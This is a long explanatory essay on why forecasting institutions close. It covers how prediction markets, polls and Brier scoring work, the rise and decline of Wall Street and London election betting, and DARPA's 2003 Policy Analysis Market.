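# Why successful forecasting institutions lose public legitimacy and get shut down

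## What is a forecasting institution, and what does it mean for one to lose legitimacy?

A forecasting institution is an ongoing arrangement that collects probability judgements from many people, combines them into one figure, and publishes that figure or delivers it to a client. Examples include an exchange where people trade contracts on elections and an online platform where government analysts estimate the chance that North Korea will test a nuclear weapon before a given date. A lone expert's prediction, however good, does not count, nor does a one-off survey, because the term implies a commitment to keep collecting, combining and checking forecasts.

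The United States has produced many of these institutions and has banned, cancelled or abandoned a good number of them. Large betting markets on presidential elections operated from 1868 to 1940 and then disappeared. In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency, dropped a planned market in geopolitical events after a political uproar. The intelligence agencies started a series of forecasting programmes from 2010 onward, and most have closed. Other forecasters have prospered. Trading on the prediction markets supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator, exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the agency's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

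A common account is that the failed institutions made good forecasts and squeamish politicians shut them down anyway. Whether that is true depends on what makes a forecast good, and on how rejecting an institution differs from losing interest in it.

### How many judgements become one number

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. US law calls these event contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a legal briefing for members of Congress, gives the usual example of a "Yes" contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. When the contract trades at $0.60, people read the price as a 60% chance that the event will happen.

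Reading the price as a probability makes sense because a trader who disagrees with the price can expect to profit from it. If "Yes" trades at 60 cents, someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to get back 70 cents on average for every 60 cents she spends, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who believes the chance is 50% expects to gain by buying "No" at about 40 cents, which pushes the price of "Yes" down. The price settles when the two pressures balance.

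Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, explain that the price equals the probability only if traders are indifferent to risk. They think this is a reasonable assumption when people stake small sums, but it fails when the event itself changes how much a dollar is worth to the traders. For example, most people would value a dollar more after a financial crash, so they would pay more for a contract that pays out after a crash than the odds justify, and the price would overstate the danger.

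Traders can deal with one another through an auction, posting the prices at which they will buy and sell, but auctions work badly when there are few traders. The economist Robin Hanson therefore designed an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it after every trade. If traders hold y shares of "Yes" and n shares of "No", the price of "Yes" as a fraction of the payout is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), where b sets how strongly the price responds to trades. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which b is 250 and each contract pays $100. Buying the first 100 "Yes" shares raises the price from $50.00 to $59.87. In the study's own markets, each trader started with 10,000 play dollars, which had no cash value.

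In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly instead of trading, and an algorithm combines them. In an example from Atanasov and colleagues, one person says 40% and another says 10%, so a plain average gives 25%. For ordinary teams, their own formula used only the most recent fifth of the forecasts on a question and gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one. It then "extremized" the resulting average p, pushing it away from 50%, by converting it to p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a). With their value of 1.5 for a, an average of 70% becomes 78%. The usual justification is that each person holds only part of the available evidence, so the average of their forecasts is closer to 50% than the combined evidence would justify.

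The formula used to combine forecasts can decide which method looks better. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls to forecast 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But polls whose participants worked in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers weighted and adjusted their forecasts.

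A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people or teams forecast the same questions and receive scores once the outcomes are known. Atanasov and colleagues note that many writers use "tournament" and "prediction poll" interchangeably. However, a tournament can also include markets, as theirs did. Each method produces an aggregated forecast, a single probability that combines many people's judgements. In the last step, called resolution, the organisers rule on whether the event happened, using criteria they wrote in advance.

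### How to tell whether the number was any good

The standard measure of forecast accuracy comes from meteorology. Brier designed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) so that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve their scores by announcing something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions, the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

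Brier originally added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure and makes 2 the worst score. Both versions are in use. Atanasov and colleagues use the doubled one, so a score of 0.20 in their work is 0.10 on the simpler scale.

Suppose five people forecast the same event at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. Their average is 70%.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
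|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mean of the five scores | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Score of the average forecast | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The average forecast beats the average forecaster by 0.02 whether or not the event happens. The gap always equals the variance of the forecasts, however skilled the forecasters are, so it is zero only when they all give the same forecast. If the event happens, the people who said 80% and 90% did better than the average forecast, but nobody could have identified them beforehand from this one question.

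Squaring also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 times 0.09, plus 0.3 times 0.49). If she says 100% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.30, because she expects to take the full penalty of 1 three times in ten. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

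Calibration is a narrower property, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Brier checked 85 Weather Bureau rain forecasts this way. It rained more often when the forecasters gave higher probabilities, but they were overconfident. When they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

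Good forecasting requires more than calibration. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a wet day from a dry one, and would have scored 0.42 on the doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored a better 0.19 because they separated the occasions. Judging forecasts in these ways takes many questions. An event that fails to happen after a 70% forecast is little evidence about the forecaster's accuracy, and the accuracy of an institution that never resolved its questions can't be measured.

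### Accuracy, usefulness and legitimacy

A forecasting institution is accurate if its forecasts score well, and useful if they help people make better decisions. Meteorologists have long kept these two properties apart. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished the quality of forecasts, or how well they match what happened, from their value, or the benefit decision makers get from using them. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote his remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions.

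A more accurate forecast doesn't always change a decision. Suppose an official will evacuate a town if the chance of a flood goes above 20%. A better model that raises the estimate from 5% to 10% doesn't change what the official does, but one that raises it from 15% to 30% leads to an evacuation. An institution can therefore be very accurate on questions where no plausible answer would change what anyone does. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a forecaster complains that this is normal, and that the field gives precise answers to questions decision makers have not asked.

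Legitimacy is the acceptance, by those affected and those in power, that an institution has the right to do what it does, whether or not they like its results. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review of 1,299 publications and conference papers, defines it similarly, as the perceived appropriateness of an organisation to a social system, judged by that system's rules, values, norms and definitions. In one of its examples, many people who would happily buy a state lottery ticket would never bet with a bookie, even at substantially better odds, because they find the lottery more acceptable.

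*Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. The descriptive sense concerns what people believe about an authority, and the normative sense concerns whether its power is justified. Explaining why an institution closed requires the descriptive sense. A forecasting market loses legitimacy in this sense when enough of the people who can stop it come to believe that it should not exist, even if they are mistaken.

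Deephouse and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the sociologists Paul Hirsch and John Andrews. A performance challenge accuses an organisation of failing at its job, while a value challenge objects to the job itself, however well the organisation does it. If critics say a forecaster's election odds were badly off, that is a performance challenge, and the forecaster can respond with a good Brier score. A good score doesn't answer a value challenge, such as the objection that nobody should make money by guessing the date of an assassination. If anything, it makes the matter worse, since a market that predicts assassinations well may do so because somebody with inside knowledge is trading.

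It also matters who objects, because citizens can disapprove of an exchange for decades without closing it, while a government can close it by order. An institution can close without losing any legitimacy if people are indifferent to it and nobody thinks it is worth funding.

### How such an institution ends

Institutions of this kind have ended, or carried on in a reduced form, in five main ways.

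1. The law prohibits it. In 2023 the CFTC barred the exchange Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control Congress, and a federal court overturned the order in 2024. Congress has also excluded cinema box-office receipts from the commodities in which exchanges may offer futures. Poor forecasting can hardly have been the reason: Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that players on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, had predicted opening-weekend takings quite accurately.
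2. Its sponsor cancels it. DARPA did this to the Policy Analysis Market in 2003. Wolfers and Zitzewitz put the decision down to an agency that preferred not to spend political capital on a tiny programme. The market had not opened, so there were no forecasts to score.
3. It runs out of money, or nobody takes ownership of it. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, list eleven US government programmes that began in 2010 or later, and give closing dates for nine of them. Several of the nine were automated systems with no human crowd, and some were research projects, which end when the research does. The three authors think that the failure to turn research into a permanent service did more damage than politics.
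4. A rival displaces it. Rhode and Strumpf (2004), in *Historical Presidential Betting Markets*, argue that the old election betting markets did a remarkable job of forecasting and disappeared largely because of scientific opinion polls and the spread of other forms of gambling.
5. The authorities allow it, but only within tight limits. The University of Iowa's election markets capped each trader's position at $500. Turnover on an event there ran to tens of thousands of dollars, against hundreds of thousands on the commercial exchange TradeSports.

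These categories describe what happened but don't explain why. A ministry that wants to get rid of an embarrassing platform can quietly let its funding lapse, which looks the same as neglect. A regulator may cap stakes so that it can tolerate a market it would otherwise ban, or simply to protect small investors.

To count as an accurate institution stopped by a loss of legitimacy, an institution must have had a record of scored forecasts before it ended, and it must have been likely to continue if nobody had objected to the practice itself. The record can usually be checked, but the evidence for the second condition is indirect because it concerns something that did not happen. One useful sign is whether the obstacle went away when the objectors did. The CFTC changed its leadership after the 2024 election and dropped its appeal in the Kalshi case in 2025, which suggests that the ban had depended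 a good deal on who was in charge.

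## Why did election betting on Wall Street disappear by the 1940s?

Betting on who will hold office is centuries old, and authorities had banned it several times before it faded from Wall Street. It came back after those earlier bans. But after the early 1940s, organised election betting disappeared from the United States for more than forty years, although the Wall Street favourite had won almost every presidential election since the 1880s.

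### Bans before Wall Street

According to *Historical Political Futures Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2008), gamblers in Rome were betting on papal elections by 1503, and people already considered it an old custom. During the long conclave of 1549, the Venetian ambassador wrote that the city's merchants knew how the voting stood and that the cardinals' attendants were betting in partnership with them. About two months in, the odds implied a 9% chance that the conclave would never choose anyone. In March 1591, Pope Gregory XIV banned betting on who would become pope, how long he would reign and whom he would make a cardinal, under penalty of excommunication. The betting went underground, and newspapers were reporting on it again in 1903 and 1922.

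In the early United States, people commonly supported a candidate by betting on him in public. Martin Van Buren, running for governor of New York in 1828, urged an ally to bet all he could on several states. According to press reports, more than $6 million changed hands in New York on the 1844 presidential election. Most published offers were boasts at even money, so they were of little use for predicting the winner.

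The main objection to election betting was that a bet could be a bribe. A candidate could buy a vote by betting $10 on his own defeat with a voter, who would collect if the candidate won. *Betting on Elections* (Orr, 2014), a legal history, traces the rules against such bets to this worry. Early judges refused to uphold wagers that involved voters because the money tainted their choice, and legislatures later made election betting a crime because a wager could disguise a bribe.

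American politicians also complained that winnings paid for election fraud. The Whig party, which lost the 1844 presidential election, alleged that gamblers backing the winner, James Polk, had financed illegal voting this way. New York's governor, Silas Wright, asked the legislature in 1845 to make election betting a crime, and by the late 1840s many states had outlawed it. Governor Joseph Ritner of Pennsylvania had denounced election betting in December 1838 as the most pernicious kind of gambling, though a few months earlier a newspaper that supported him had offered to bet $10,000 on his victory.

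### How the Wall Street market worked

After the Civil War, betting with real odds became concentrated in New York. At first it ran through pools, in which bettors bought fixed-price shares in a common pot and those who had backed the winner divided it. The system broke down over the 1876 election, on which bettors had staked about $4 million. The parties accused each other of manufacturing votes, and for months nobody could say who had won. John Morrissey, the leading pool-seller and an active Democrat, cancelled the pools and returned the stakes, minus his commission. Many bettors were furious, and the dispute helped persuade the state legislature to outlaw pool-selling in its next session.

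Election betting revived in the mid-1880s in a different form, around the Curb, an outdoor stock market on Broad Street, and in the big Broadway hotels. A middleman called a betting commissioner matched two people who disagreed, held both stakes until the result was known, and paid the winner, keeping 5% of the winnings whoever won. At odds of 5 to 1, which imply an 83% chance of winning, one bettor might put up $500 on the favourite and the other $100 against. If the favourite won, his backer got back his $500 and $95 of the other man's $100. Because the commissioner usually held the money in advance, the loser could not refuse to pay. A commissioner who trusted both parties accepted signed promises instead.

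New York newspapers, including the *Times*, the *Sun* and the *World*, printed the odds almost daily from early October until the election in 1896, 1900, 1904, 1916 and 1924 (Rhode and Strumpf, quoted by the radio station KUNC, 2012). Around 1900 the papers also printed bettors' names and their stakes, often thousands of dollars. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) matched 72 of these bettors to the 1900 census. Bankers and brokers made up 44% of them, compared with 0.6% of the city's male workers, and none had a blue-collar job. Other Americans made "freak bets" without money, perhaps half a million of them in 1900. The loser might have to push the winner around in a wheelbarrow or literally eat crow.

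New York prohibited organised election betting. It let private individuals make casual bets, but anyone who did so lost the right to vote. According to a 1912 newspaper article quoted in *How the American Public Perceived Electoral Competition in the States* (Perez, 2022), a man from Mars who saw the betting would be astonished to hear that every state forbade it.

New York tightened its gambling laws with the Hart-Agnew Act of 1908, which made professional bookmaking with written bets illegal. A 1910 amendment extended the ban to spoken bets. Legislators mainly targeted horse racing, but election betting also shrank for several years. In 1912 the association that ran the Curb warned its members that it might suspend anyone who placed bets or reported alleged bets to the press. Commissioners responded by rewriting their contracts as memoranda between "friends" and raising their fees to cover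 the legal risk.

Then enforcement slackened, and the market peaked in 1916. Bettors staked about $10 million on the contest between Woodrow Wilson and Charles Evans Hughes, who had signed the Hart-Agnew Act as governor. That was more than twice what the campaigns spent.

The exchanges tried repeatedly to distance themselves from election betting. In May 1924 both the New York Stock Exchange and the Curb barred their members from election gambling, and in late 1927 they also blocked a form of contract that gamblers had been using. The exchanges distinguished their business, which spreads the risks of investment, from bets on horses and prize fights, which only move money between gamblers. Rhode and Strumpf point out that an election bet could do either. A factory owner who fears a candidate's tariff policy could bet on that candidate as insurance, and the odds would give everyone else a forecast.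 In practice, though, most people seem to have bet on the candidate they wanted to win, which added to their risk.

The rules made respectable people unwilling to bet under their own names. Large bets continued, and by the 1920s and 1930s newspapers were reporting six-figure stakes from unnamed figures in business and entertainment.

### How good the odds were

The best-known figure on the market's accuracy comes from *The (Surprisingly) Long History of Political Stock Markets* (Strumpf, 2008). In the 15 presidential elections from 1884 to 1940, the mid-October underdog won only once, in 1916. According to The Economist's *Betting markets are useful when politics is chaotic* (2024), the favourite won 11 of the other races, and the remaining three had no favourite because the betting was essentially tied.

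Betting correctly predicted eleven of twelve elections several weeks before the vote and without scientific polls, which is a strong record. Contemporaries trusted it. Newspapers called the leading bookmakers "oracles", and Wilson, days before he won in 1912, dismissed doubts by saying that the gentlemen of Wall Street "do not bet 5 to 1 on their own destruction". But twelve elections are too few to show whether candidates at 5 to 1 won five times out of six.

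Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 newspaper quotes of betting odds covering 52 races for president, governor of New York and mayor of New York City. The odds were too cautious. Candidates with an implied chance above 70% almost always won, and those below 30% almost always lost. A candidate's party and incumbency also helped predict the result even after allowing for the odds, so the odds did not reflect everything the public knew. The sample is smaller than it looks, because all these quotes cover only 52 outcomes.

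Forecasts for individual states were less accurate. Perez found that a month before the 1896 election, one firm of New York bookmakers had picked the right winner in 72% of states and the wrong one in 12, though some of those 12 were very close.

### Did the market beat the polls?

Many advocates of prediction markets argue that markets forecast elections better than polls do. The Wall Street record alone cannot settle this, because there were no scientific polls until the mid-1930s. *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) compares the two. It measures how closely betting prices from the last days of 30 presidential campaigns matched the Democratic share of the two-party vote. Fourteen of the campaigns were from 1880 to 1932, and 16 were from 1936 to 2008.

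Prices and votes are measured on different scales, so they first converted each price p to its log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A price of 50 cents becomes 0, 75 cents becomes 1.1 and 90 cents becomes 2.2. They then fitted a straight line. For the earlier period the line is

vote share = 51.09 + 4.75 × log odds

so a Democrat trading at 75 cents on the eve of the election could expect about 56% of the vote.

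Before polling, the log odds in betting markets had a correlation of 0.96 with the vote, but from 1936 the correlation was only 0.65. The typical miss, measured as the root mean squared error, rose from 2.30 percentage points to 4.36. Late polls from 1936 to 2008 missed by 2.72 points. So the betting market before polling was about as accurate as modern polls, and the later markets were a good deal less accurate than either.

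They then put polls and prices into one equation and found that the prices added nothing. The estimated effect of the price was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The later prices mostly followed the polls, even when the polls were wrong. In 1948 the polls had Thomas Dewey beating Harry Truman and Dewey's price stood at 89 cents, so if there was evidence that Truman might win, the bettors had missed it too.

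This comparison undercuts the claim that markets beat polls, but it has limits. On the eve of an election, the polls already reflect almost everything worth knowing, so a market can add little. It might add more in July, but the historical prices are too sparse to check. The later prices also come from the dwindling Wall Street market up to 1960, London bookmakers from 1976 to 1988, and online exchanges after that, so the drop in accuracy doesn't track the decline of one institution. The comparison does support a narrower conclusion, that a large real-money market can provide much of the information that polls would where there are none.

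Newspapers adopted polls before polls were more accurate than the old betting market. Erikson and Wlezien conclude that through at least 1948, polls were less accurate than the betting odds had been before 1936. From 1952 onward, polls were more accurate than the old market had been, with a typical miss of only 1.39 points.

### The rise of the pollsters

Straw polls, informal counts of voting intentions, had competed with betting odds for decades. The *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, ran the most famous one, which had picked the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. In 1936 the magazine mailed about 10 million ballot cards, got back nearly 2.4 million, and forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 54% to 41%. Roosevelt won 61% of the vote, and two years later the magazine was out of business.

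The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll went wrong mainly because most of the Roosevelt supporters on its mailing list never returned their ballots. Textbooks usually blame the list itself, which the magazine drew largely from telephone directories and car registrations and which supposedly left out poorer voters. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, rejects this explanation, citing a May 1937 Gallup survey that asked people how they had voted and whether they had received a *Digest* ballot. Voters with telephones and cars had also backed Roosevelt.

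George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley, who questioned much smaller samples chosen to resemble the electorate, all correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win, though Gallup considerably underestimated his vote. They became the new authorities on public opinion. The Wall Street odds had also favoured Roosevelt, so the market did not lose its standing because of a bad forecast.

Rhode and Strumpf counted the articles that several search terms returned for presidential election years in the online archives of two newspapers. The counts for the *New York Times* were:

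| Year | Odds on Wall Street | Betting on elections | *Digest* poll | Gallup's poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 13 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| 1920 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 1924 | 47 | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| 1928 | 11 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| 1932 | 10 | 5 | 142 | 0 |
| 1936 | 10 | 3 | 116 | 2 |
| 1940 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 81 |
| 1944 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 66 |
| 1948 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

Polls may explain the final drop in the paper's coverage of the Wall Street odds, between 1936 and 1940, which came just as Gallup arrived. But coverage had already fallen from 47 articles in 1924 to 11 in 1928, before scientific polls existed. By 1932, the *Digest*'s unscientific poll was getting far more space than the odds. Coverage is also a poor guide to the amount of betting, since scattered evidence suggests that more money changed hands in 1932 and 1936 than at the end of the 1920s. Nor did Gallup's polls simply replace betting news in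 the *Washington Post*, which subscribed to his service. Its articles on election betting rose from 7 in 1932 to 15 in 1936, then fell to 8 in both 1940 and 1944, while its Gallup articles rose from 14 in 1936 to 140 in 1940 and 204 in 1944.

### Five explanations

Rhode and Strumpf list five reasons why the market had largely disappeared by 1944, including scientific polling and the loss of leading commissioners. The trade had become concentrated. In the early 1920s, Samuel Solomon, known as Sam Boston, and the Silinsky brothers jointly owned two of the three firms that dominated it on Wall Street. Boston quit after a double-cross led to the killing of a close associate. John Doyle, another prominent commissioner, retired and then died.

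The third reason is Mayor Fiorello La Guardia's campaign against illegal gambling, which included raids on brokers' offices. By 1944 a New York newspaper was reporting that betting commissioners had become hard to find in the financial district. The money available for betting was also shrinking. Wartime taxes were high, and Tammany Hall, the Democratic political machine that had often bet on its own candidates, went bankrupt in 1943 after years without the city jobs and favours that had sustained it. The last reason is that New York legalised betting on horse races in 1939. Gamblers could now bet lawfully several times a day at the track, whereas elections came once or twice a year.

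Several of these explanations fit the quiet market of 1944 better than the four decades that followed. Commissioners can be replaced, wars end, and the market had recovered from an earlier police crackdown after 1908. Polling and legal racing, by contrast, were permanent changes. Rhode and Strumpf's original 2004 article attributes the decline mainly to these two, and the timing broadly supports that. The newspaper counts can't show that bettors stopped because editors stopped printing odds, though a market with less publicity plausibly attracted less money.

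Moral disapproval is not on the list as a separate cause, and it is unlikely to have been the main one. Critics had called election betting corrupt since the 1820s, yet the market peaked eight years after the state outlawed organised bookmaking. Newspapers had printed the odds all that time because they had no credible alternative, until Gallup began supplying weekly polls that had nothing to do with gambling.

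Polls drew criticism too, and soon after 1936 some people were calling them a threat to democracy, according to the American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946), a pamphlet for soldiers. But Gallup and Roper presented their work as democratic, a way of representing the whole population, as Igo describes in *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*. Bookmakers could not have made that case for a market in which nearly half of the known bettors were bankers and brokers.

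The old objections mattered because they had left election betting illegal. Once polls took away the public's reason to tolerate the betting and it lost its place in the newspapers, no lawful business was left to defend the market, and the law made it difficult to revive.

### Britain banned it and then let it back

The London Stock Exchange had an election market from 1910 to 1931. Members traded "majorities", contracts whose value depended on how many seats a party won. In 1929 the Labour politician Josiah Wedgwood bought Labour at 246 seats, at £20 a seat. The party won 287, so he made £820, more than twice his election expenses. Beers's *Political Betting in Historical Context* reports that newspapers followed the prices daily in that campaign, although the market was a poor guide to results. It underestimated the swing against Labour in 1924, overestimated the Conservatives in 1929,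 and badly underestimated Labour's collapse in 1931. Rhode and Strumpf think the 1929 prices were more accurate than Beers does.

The 1931 forecasting error ended election betting on the London Stock Exchange. One client lost so much that he went to court to avoid paying his broker, arguing that the contract was only a wager. The judge agreed, and the Gaming Act of 1845 barred courts from enforcing wagers. The Stock Exchange's governing council banned the contracts in 1932. The bad forecast contributed to the closure through an unpaid debt. New York's commissioners had mostly avoided that problem by holding the stakes in advance.

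Betting then moved to bookmakers and, after the war, declined to very little. Opinion polls hardly replaced it at first. Butler (1980), in *Opinion polls in democratic societies*, recalls that everyone took a 1945 newspaper poll for a gimmick when it put Labour, which went on to win, six points ahead of Winston Churchill's Conservatives.

Open political betting returned in October 1963, when the bookmaker Ladbrokes offered odds on who would succeed Harold Macmillan as Conservative leader. According to *History of the Political Punter* (2019), R. A. Butler was the favourite at 5/4, an implied chance of 44%, but lost to Alec Douglas-Home at 16/1, or about 6%. Political betting grew anyway. Racing Post's *Why you don’t have to be a loony to bet on elections* recounts that William Hill, the country's largest bookmaker, had refused election bets, and that its founder had argued publicly with the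 head of Ladbrokes over whether taking them was moral. William Hill began accepting them in 1964. Political betting totalled about £1 million by the end of that year, and bookmakers took more than £2.1 million on the 1966 general election, despite complaints that the betting was immoral and influenced voters.

Election betting grew in Britain even though the country by then had opinion polls and high-street betting shops where people could bet on horses all day. This suggests that polls and legal racing were not enough to end election betting. The important difference was probably that British bookmakers could offer election odds openly and lawfully, while a New York commissioner who wanted to start again in 1948 would still have been breaking the law.

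## Why did the Pentagon cancel the Policy Analysis Market within a day?

In the summer of 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was within weeks of opening the Policy Analysis Market. DARPA had funded the market so that people could trade on the stability of eight Middle Eastern countries. On 28 July two senators denounced it as a betting parlour for terrorism, and DARPA cancelled it the next morning. One of the designers calls the accusation false, but DARPA's own documents support a good part of it.

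### What DARPA was paying for

The idea predated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hanson recounts in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA in 2000 to fund research on prediction markets. The agency asked for proposals in May 2001 and later named the programme FutureMAP, for Futures Markets Applied to Prediction. Such markets had done well at predicting elections, film takings and printer sales, and DARPA wanted to know whether they would work on military questions.

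Two small firms, Neoteric Technologies and Net Exchange, won grants of $100,000 each that December. Neoteric worked with professors at the University of Iowa. Net Exchange, founded by John Ledyard of Caltech, hired Hanson and David Porter of George Mason University. DARPA had planned to continue only one of the two projects, with $750,000 over two years, but more money became available and it continued both. Net Exchange's project became the Policy Analysis Market.

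Net Exchange first hoped to cover the whole world. It limited the market to Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey because the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, charged a high price for judging afterwards how much instability each country had seen. For each country and quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement.

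*The Policy Analysis Market*, a two-page description by Polk, Hanson and colleagues for a June 2003 conference, lists two further kinds of contract. Global contracts would cover matters such as US economic output, world trade, deaths from terrorism and US military deaths. "Special event" contracts would cover yes-or-no events in the near future, which traders would nominate and the market's staff would approve or reject.

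The designers cared most about conditional questions. They wanted to know, for example, how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, how that would affect neighbouring countries, and how all of this would affect the price of oil. An official choosing between policies needs forecasts of what will probably happen under each option.

### How a market in combinations works

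Conditional questions multiply quickly. Eight yes-or-no questions have 256 possible combinations of answers, and no crowd is large enough to keep an ordinary market active in all of them. Polk and colleagues expected thin trading even with 10,000 traders. Net Exchange saw this problem at the end of the project's first phase, when a dozen students traded combinations for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades. Hanson calls this "a serious failure".

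The team replaced the auction with a dealer, an extension of the automated market maker Hanson had designed. The dealer keeps one table of prices for all the combinations of answers instead of running a separate market for each question. The market's website illustrated the idea with two questions, whether Jordan's monarchy would fall and whether Iraq's government would survive a month of war (reproduced in Looney 2004, *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*).

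| Combination | Price at first | Price after the trade | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's government survives, Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.20 | loses $20 |
| Iraq's government survives, Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.30 | gains $20 |
| Iraq's government falls, Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.05 | $0.05 | nothing |
| Iraq's government falls, Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.45 | $0.45 | nothing |

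The dealer calculates every other price from these four. A bet that the Jordanian monarchy will fall is priced at 30 cents plus 5 cents, or 35 cents. The chance that the monarchy will fall if Iraq's government survives is 30 divided by 50, or 60%.

Suppose a specialist on Jordan thinks that this 60% should be 40%. She has no opinion about the war in Iraq, so she changes only the conditional probability. To keep all the prices consistent, the dealer moves 10 cents from the first combination to the second and leaves the other two alone. The overall price of the monarchy's fall immediately drops from 35 to 25 cents, although nobody has traded on it directly.

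*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) gives the payment rule. In its logarithmic version, a trader receives b × ln(new price ÷ old price) for whichever combination comes true, where b sets the size of the stakes. With b at $50, the specialist gains or loses about $20 if Iraq's government survives. If it falls, her bet is cancelled. If her 40% estimate is right, she gains about $4 on average when the bet counts, so she has a reason to correct the price. She deposits the $20 in advance to cover a possible loss.

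The next trader gets the same deal, starting from her prices. The prices in between cancel out of the total, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between its own starting prices and the last trader's. With eight yes-or-no questions, b at $50 and equal starting prices, the sponsor could lose at most $277, however many people traded.

Because of this subsidy, someone who knows about an obscure question can always trade on it, even if no one else knows anything about it. Net Exchange had set aside $50,000 for the subsidy, so it limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. Looney gives the limit as $100.

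Net Exchange tested the design in a laboratory at Caltech, where six students had five minutes to set 255 independent prices. The team compared the dealer with an ordinary market in single events and with a combinatorial auction that matched packages of offers. The dealer and the auction both beat the ordinary market, and Hanson reports that the dealer was the most accurate. The journal version, *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009), also describes a smaller test with three people and three variables, and comparisons with people who estimated alone.

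The experiment is good evidence that the dealer can combine scattered pieces of information. But the experimenters had handed out those pieces themselves, so the experiment could not show whether amateurs and specialists on the internet knew anything useful about Syria.

### The fight over surveillance

In 2002 John Poindexter, a retired admiral, became a DARPA executive. He was notorious for his part in the Iran-contra affair, the 1980s scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. DARPA moved FutureMAP into his Information Awareness Office. The office's main project was Total Information Awareness, a system for finding signs of terrorist plots in large collections of data. Opponents feared that the system would search Americans' medical and financial records.

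Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, led the opposition. Early in 2003 he won passage of a law that barred DARPA from deploying the system without the approval of Congress. DARPA also had to explain the project, and on 20 May it issued its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), which uses the project's softened new name and includes two pages on FutureMAP.

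The market was public knowledge before July, and the early coverage caused no outcry. A trade weekly, *Securities Industry News*, ran a story in March under the headline "Project Seeks Terror Clues in Marts", according to *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, singled out the programme within three days of DARPA's report, and its review, EFF (2003), quoted the question about terrorism that would cause trouble in July.

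By July the Senate's defence spending bill cut off all money for Poindexter's office, but the House bill did not, so a conference committee of both chambers would have to settle the difference. Wyden spoke of putting "the final nail in this coffin", and Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) reported that he and Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, wanted to make sure the Senate's cuts survived.

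Critics could point to the market's own website. Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, had put it up to attract traders. In the faint background of a sample screen he had included some colourful special events, among them the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Registration was due to open on Friday 1 August. The public plan was for trading to start on 1 October, with 10,000 traders by January. Hanson says that because funding was uncertain, the team had actually settled on a trial from 1 September with 100 testers, who would each get $100 to trade with, and on public trading from January.

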